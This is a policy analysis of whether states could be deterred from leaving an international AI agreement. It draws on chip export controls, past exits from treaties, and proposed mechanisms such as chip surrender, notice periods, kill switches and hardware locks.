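| September 2025 | Brings in the Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
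| December 2025 – January 2026 | Agrees to license the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts computing power rented abroad | Tighter |

None of the three restrictions from 2025 lasted more than four months. A government planning to leave an AI regime could reasonably hope that an American cut-off would also end in a deal. But some controls have held. The United States has never allowed China to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although Nvidia asked for permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

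U.S. officials have also disagreed with each other over export controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, which WilmerHale's lawyers take as a sign that officials were split over whether to issue it. An AI regime could oblige its members to cut off a state that left. A president would find that obligation harder to drop than a national policy, but officials would still decide how strictly to apply it.

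Nvidia's H200 sales to China largely failed because Beijing limited how many chips its companies could buy, according to udn's *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸* (2026). The American terms were also strict. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a 25 per cent tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers. Kessler testified in July that very few chips had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

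By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. China might be keener on more advanced chips, but the threat of a cut-off can do little to deter a government that is already turning chips away.

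### G42

Conditional access seems to have worked with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials and members of Congress worried that it might pass technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

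In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips.

G42 made a real concession, but it was fairly easy to persuade. It wanted the best chips, which only American companies sold, and Huawei could not have offered anything similar. The American government also held back the chips until well after G42 had changed suppliers. Once a company has received its chips, it has less reason to keep its promises, although it will still want the next generation. G42's case therefore suggests that supplier states can set conditions for joining a regime, but it is weaker evidence that they would punish a rich and friendly state for leaving.

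### American exits outside arms control

The United States has left several arms treaties, as well as an agreement whose benefits depended on American participation. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He then restored American sanctions, under which foreign companies that did business with Iran could lose access to American banks and markets.

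Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the European Union stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after the United States left, and tried to preserve Iran's benefits from it. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but most large companies obeyed them anyway. The French oil company Total, which said that American banks took part in over 90 per cent of its financing, gave up a large gas project in Iran. Britain, France and Germany set up a trade channel that avoided the dollar, but it completed only one transaction in four years.

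Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to under 500,000 by late 2019. A single state outside the deal had cut a member's main export by more than 80 per cent. By 2024 exports had recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all of it sold to China, so the loss had fallen to 40 per cent. If one large customer or supplier ignores a cut-off, q can halve within a few years.

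The United States lost a little by leaving the Iran nuclear deal, which allowed any participant to restore UN sanctions on Iran if Iran broke its commitments. When the United States tried to do this in 2020, 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council refused to go along, most of them because it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used the same right successfully in 2025. The other parties imposed no penalty on the United States for leaving.

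In January 2026 Trump announced a plan to leave 66 international bodies. The plan is less sweeping than it sounds. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful of them are on the list, among them the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some entries, such as the United Nations University, have no member states. The list does include the UN's main climate treaty, but not the UN itself, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

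The Trump administration mostly stayed in the organizations it could control. It might therefore stay in an AI regime if it had a veto, for example on the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose. The other members would then have to accept that the United States could block action against itself while it remained a member.

A powerful state's exit can also prompt others to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits don't lead to others, but that exits by economically or politically powerful states are more likely to. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left over the next five years.

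### Could the allies refuse the United States?

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together could stop the United States from getting new AI chips. Belfield attributes their cooperation with the current export controls to shared concern about China and to their alliances with the United States. Both motives would discourage them from cutting off the United States.

They also rely on American protection. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and Japan more than 50,000. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for its help if China attacks. The Netherlands depends on NATO at a time when Russia is at war in Europe. Taiwan's government would be very unlikely to give up that protection to enforce a rule about training runs, unless it thought the American AI project was an even greater danger than China.

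The United States could also retaliate within the chip supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that it makes in San Diego, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American equipment and design software. Washington used this leverage in 2020, when it claimed authority over foreign chips made with American tools and TSMC then stopped making chips for Huawei. TSMC also earns about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, and no other market could replace them.

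Allies have occasionally used chip supplies against each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. South Korean companies kept producing and found other suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. But both countries depend on the United States for their defence, not on each other.

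The four would have a better chance if they acted together, because the United States could not punish all of them without stopping its own supply of chips. They could also take milder steps than an embargo, such as delivering machines late or giving other customers priority. The United States would probably try to divide them by offering one a separate deal. It could also wait longer than they could, because it has a large stock of chips.

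### The groupings of late 2026

The US-led group Pax Silica includes most of the states that would have to cooperate in a cut-off. It began in December 2025, when the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first summit but did not sign its declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The Emirates signed in January 2026. The Netherlands, Germany, Kazakhstan and the European Commission were among nine parties that joined in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The group had 26 signatories by November, according to The Standard.

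On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of the others signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed on definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called the protection of both "a shared endeavor", and planned five working groups. They also reaffirmed that they would cooperate to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technology. The declaration is not binding, so it does not oblige them to cut anyone off. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign it.

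Pax Silica also has a different aim from an AI governance regime. In The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI, Critical Minerals*, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" and says governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. One of its projects, Pax Pass, would speed trusted shipments of AI equipment through customs, starting in Panama. Members could deny Pax Pass to a state that left, but this would only delay its shipments.

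Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the United States announced that advanced chips going there would need a licence. If members face such restrictions anyway, they have less to lose by leaving.

China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai whose stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Standard reports that it had 37 members by November. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom. The courses cannot replace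 chips, but China could use WAICO to offer more when its industry has a surplus.

Many governments would rather not choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with China days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO but import American chips, and all three came under the new American licence requirement in November. Such states might formally join a cut-off but check their data centres' customers less carefully.

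The United States can put pressure on other countries in the supply chain. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Both steps came amid growing American scrutiny of chip smuggling, so much of the enforcement in these countries would probably stop if the US government lost interest.

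### How each departure would probably go

If a country that makes no advanced chips left, the United States could cut off most of its supply with little harm to itself, because few importers could retaliate and Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere. For large new data centres, q might be 0.8 or higher. Over the following years, the country could replace some of the lost supply through smugglers, lenient neighbours and eventually Chinese suppliers. The United States might also exempt a country it needed for other reasons, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. The United Arab Emirates would be a good candidate because it is rich and hosts American military bases.

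If an allied supplier such as the Netherlands or South Korea left, the other members could deny it finished chips, but they would still need its machines or memory. A long cut-off would hurt both sides, so they would probably spend the notice period bargaining over the supplier's return. The United States would have the stronger position because it guarantees the supplier's security. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to its joining as one. The regime might therefore have to bind Taiwan through a separate arrangement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to inspect its nuclear plants.

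**China.** Supplier states would be more willing to act against China than against one another, because fear of its capabilities is already the reason for their present controls. They would probably keep withholding the most advanced chips. Judging by 2025, they would be less firm about broader measures if China cut off rare earths in response, and q for those measures might be below a half. WAICO members might also help Chinese companies rent computing power. China's loss would depend mostly on how much the regime had supplied to it before it left.

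If the United States left, q would probably be close to zero, at least for the first few years, because its allies would be reluctant to refuse to supply it and no other state could force them to. It would still risk China following it out. MIRI warns that members with their own chips may abandon an agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop a state that is breaking the limits. If those members left, nobody would remain to enforce the cut-off.

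## Can an agreement be written so that leaving costs more?

Suppliers may hesitate to punish a state after it has left, so the drafters of an agreement might try to impose a penalty before it leaves. They could require a departing state to surrender its chips first, or let other members switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues included a duty to surrender chips in their draft and listed several stronger measures that they left out.

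### Surrendering the chips

The proposed agreement has no end date. Article XV lets a party withdraw on the same "supreme interests" ground as most arms treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. During that year, it must help certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or send them abroad to a holder that the Executive Council approves.

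The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, which would cost about $110 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. If China left, it would lose these chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. No state lost anything comparable in the six departures from arms treaties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. Even the right to reclaim nuclear equipment covers only what a supplier delivered and what the buyer produced with it.

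But the departing government would have to carry out this duty against its own interest. A government that left because it disliked how the agreement was run might comply and lose most of its AI industry, while one that left to build superintelligence would keep its chips. The second government would be breaking the agreement instead of lawfully leaving it, but it would have the hardware it wanted. Article XV would therefore burden the least dangerous departing states the most.

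The Executive Council acts by consensus, and a member that has given notice to leave apparently keeps its seat for the year, so the United States or China could also block any plan for its own chips. In an online version of the treaty, *Article XV*, an agency called the ISIA approves who takes the chips. That would help only if the agency could decide without the departing state's consent.

Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and kept developing nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. They propose making clear in advance that a withdrawing state gives up any right to AI infrastructure and remains exposed to the use of force under Article XII.

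### The threat of force

Except in an emergency, members should try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use the sabotage, seizures or military strikes that Article XII allows. They may act before a project begins if credible evidence shows that it is imminent. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but the attacker does not need its permission.

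Strictly speaking, this penalizes building superintelligence rather than leaving, because members and non-members face the same threat of attack. A state that left and built nothing dangerous would in principle be safe, but it might struggle to prove this if it had kept large clusters that nobody could inspect. Leaving would then raise the risk of an attack even for a state with modest plans.

The threat of attack is much more believable against states without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, and few governments would threaten to do it unless they thought superintelligence was at least as dangerous. Under Article XII,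 members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise.

### How much notice?

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, in case a state outside the agreement suddenly buys enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. Members would then need to withdraw before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave before their new rival finished building. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so most had longer notice periods. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, the Outer Space Treaty requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

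Finke's short notice period is meant to help a member that needs to leave, while Scher and colleagues' twelve months are meant to help the members that stay. The right length also depends on the training limit. Finke assumes a limit that only a very large data centre could reach. About 750 H100s would be enough to reach Scher and colleagues' limit, and a company could install those in much less than four months. By Finke's reasoning, members of the stricter agreement would need an even shorter notice period, which would leave little time to dismantle anything.

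A year's notice would give the other members time to negotiate, improve their cyber defences and prepare their own exits. It could also help the leaving state by giving it time to buy more chips. If its stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by about a third in four months and more than double in twelve. An agreement could prevent this by ending a member's right to buy chips on the day it gives notice.

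A notice period cannot hold a state that ignores it or claims, as North Korea did, to have served nearly all of it already. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in about nine hours, so a government that wanted to break the limit could do so long before either notice period ended. A long notice period is most useful when a government intends to respect it, or when inspectors can quickly tell that it does not.

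Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless the parties settled the conditions for relaxing its limits or agreed to extend it for two more years. A state that wanted to leave could wait for it to expire and incur no exit cost. AI companies could spend its last months preparing to expand as soon as the limits lapsed.

Drafters could instead omit the right to withdraw. Finke would prefer this if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But Helfer found that governments under enough pressure leave even organisations with no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They all came back within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as temporary. A state that left an AI regime, however, might need only a few months to build what it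 wanted.

### Switches in each other's data centres

Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install shut-down switches in both countries' large clusters, so that either side could permanently disable the other's chips. A state that left could lose all its large clusters on the first day. It would lose the AI services it already ran and the means to train better models, so L in the accounting formula would rise and G would fall. The loss would not depend on Taiwan or South Korea agreeing to stop selling it chips.

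A switch triggered by a signal is easy to defeat. A government preparing to leave could first disconnect its data centres from outside networks or remove the switches. Inspectors would need regular access to some of the most sensitive buildings in both countries to check that the switches still worked.

The switches could also make a crisis worse. If a state was about to leave, it and its rival would each have a reason to disable the other's chips first. A hacker who stole the codes could shut down the AI that banks and hospitals relied on.

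China has already objected to chips that it only suspected of containing such a device. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and said publicly that they never should. Remote shutdown is closer to reality for chipmaking machines. In 2024 ASML reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

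### Locks that need renewing

A hardware lock stops a chip unless it keeps receiving permission, so disconnecting the chip would not help its owner. Scher and colleagues describe a system in which every new AI chip would need continuing approval from several parties.

A state's losses on the first day after leaving would depend on how long each permission lasted. With thirty-day permissions, Horinger could complete a training run more than eighty times the agreement's limit before its chips stopped. To prevent even one run at the limit, the other members would have to renew permission every few hours, and an ordinary network failure could then shut down a hospital's software.

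The voting rule also matters. Suppose a state needs approval from each of five other governments, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of refusing without good reason. An innocent state would then have almost a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its chips. If three approvals were enough, that risk would nearly disappear, but a state that left could keep its chips running if three friendly governments approved.

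Rivals would also have to trust the lock itself. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security chips are probably not secure enough, because their makers designed them for lower stakes and hurried to sell them. Governments might also suspect a hidden weakness. Some people have speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If one bloc alone designed the lock's processor, it could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips at will.

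Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs could design the device together, or each could supply its own processor. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the chip would shut down if their outputs differed. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and testers would take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

If the testers examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. For a batch of 100, the chance would be only about 10 per cent. A hundred altered chips as fast as H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in about 290 days. Aarne and Petrie propose several other checks, so sampling would not have to catch every altered chip, but when the training limit is low, a small number of missed chips could be enough to reach it.

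No AI chip on sale in late 2026 is known to have a lock that several governments control. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around current methods of remote monitoring, so they want inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until the technology improves. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge the digital proofs that Intel and AMD processors use to show they are secure. Nvidia's system for protecting AI work relies on such proofs. The researchers needed physical access to the machine, which a state leaving the agreement would have.

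Locks on new chips would also leave existing chips unlocked. Those chips would become a smaller share of the world's total as companies made new ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on their number, not their share. Some older chips might accept a lock through a software update if their owners agreed to install it.

### Chips on foreign soil

Members could also keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if the owner left the agreement. This needs no new technology, since companies already run large data centres abroad. A state that left could lose all its computing power in the host country on the first day, if the host was willing to act.

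The sanctions on Russia suggest that a host might freeze another state's assets but hesitate to go further. In February 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held in Belgium. In December 2025 EU governments set aside a plan to use the money for a loan to Ukraine, after Belgium objected that it might face lawsuits and Russian retaliation. Freezing would be enough for an AI regime, because the owner could not use a data centre that the host had switched off. But Russia did not end its war when it lost access to its reserves.

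A host could abuse its position by spying on the work or threatening to cut off a customer during an unrelated dispute. The owner could also threaten the host. The United States and China would be very unlikely to keep military systems in a host country, and few countries have enough spare electricity to host much of either one's computing. Hosting would suit smaller states better, since many already rent computing power abroad.

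### Would states still join?

A government may refuse to join an agreement that it could not afford to leave. Suppose that membership is worth 30 to a state after the costs of compliance, and the state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will one day have to leave. It should join only if:

**30 > 0.2 × cost of leaving**

The state would accept an exit cost of up to 150. If it put the chance of having to leave at 5 per cent, it would accept up to 600, and at 50 per cent only 60. Helfer likewise argues that a strict exit clause discourages less committed states from joining, while a lenient one works like insurance and lets states agree to more demanding rules.

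A high exit cost can also attract members, because it binds their rivals too. If the clause raised the value of membership from 30 to 50 by making the rival's promise more believable, the state in the example would accept an exit cost of 250 instead of 150.

Drafters also need to consider members that would cheat instead of leaving. Suppose a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose 200, so its expected loss is 100. If it would lose 150 by leaving, it does better to cheat. Doubling the penalty to 400 would raise the expected loss from cheating to 200, but it would also frighten honest states. A state with a 5 per cent chance of being punished by mistake would expect to lose 20, which is two-thirds of what membership was worth to it. Raising the chance of catching a cheat to 90 per cent would bring the expected loss from cheating to 180 with the penalty still at 200.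 Better inspections can therefore make a costly exit clause workable without larger penalties, which may drive members away.

The best evidence on how exit terms affect participation comes from environmental treaties. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. Compared with agreements that required exactly 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the odds that a state would sign between 2004 and 2014 were about ten times higher for agreements with a longer notice period and about a sixth as high for those with a shorter one.

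This suggests that long notice periods do not deter states from signing, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required more than 12 months, and in the previous decade states were less likely to sign agreements with such long periods. Peacock and colleagues also note that a longer notice period adds little to the burden of signing an environmental treaty. That would not be true of an agreement to surrender a country's AI chips. For such an agreement, their result on enforcement is probably more relevant. The odds of signing were about 85 per cent lower for agreements that allowed sanctions or similar penalties for non-compliance.

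### Great powers and weaker states

Most of these designs would work against a state that imports its chips. Its new chips could all arrive with locks, much of its computing power may already be abroad, and it could not easily resist inspectors or an air strike. But such a state would lose a great deal anyway if suppliers stopped selling to it. The extra measures would matter mainly because they would also deprive it of the chips it already had.

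Article XV and a long notice period would do little to keep the United States or China in an agreement, because nobody could force either one to give up its chips. Switches, locks or foreign data centres might work better, since the other side would already control the chips when the dispute began. Locks on imported chips would still leave China with Huawei's chips, unless it let foreign inspectors into its factories. The United States would have to give other governments power over most of the world's AI computing. A government that accepted such terms would probably fear superintelligence so much that it would have little wish to leave.

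Limits on what members can accumulate may be easier for a great power to accept. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave. They would also control sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a factory can keep supplying a state for many years after it leaves. The Coalition Technical Body could require slow connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still allow existing models to run. A state that left would have to rewire its data centres before it could train a leading model, giving the other members more time to respond.
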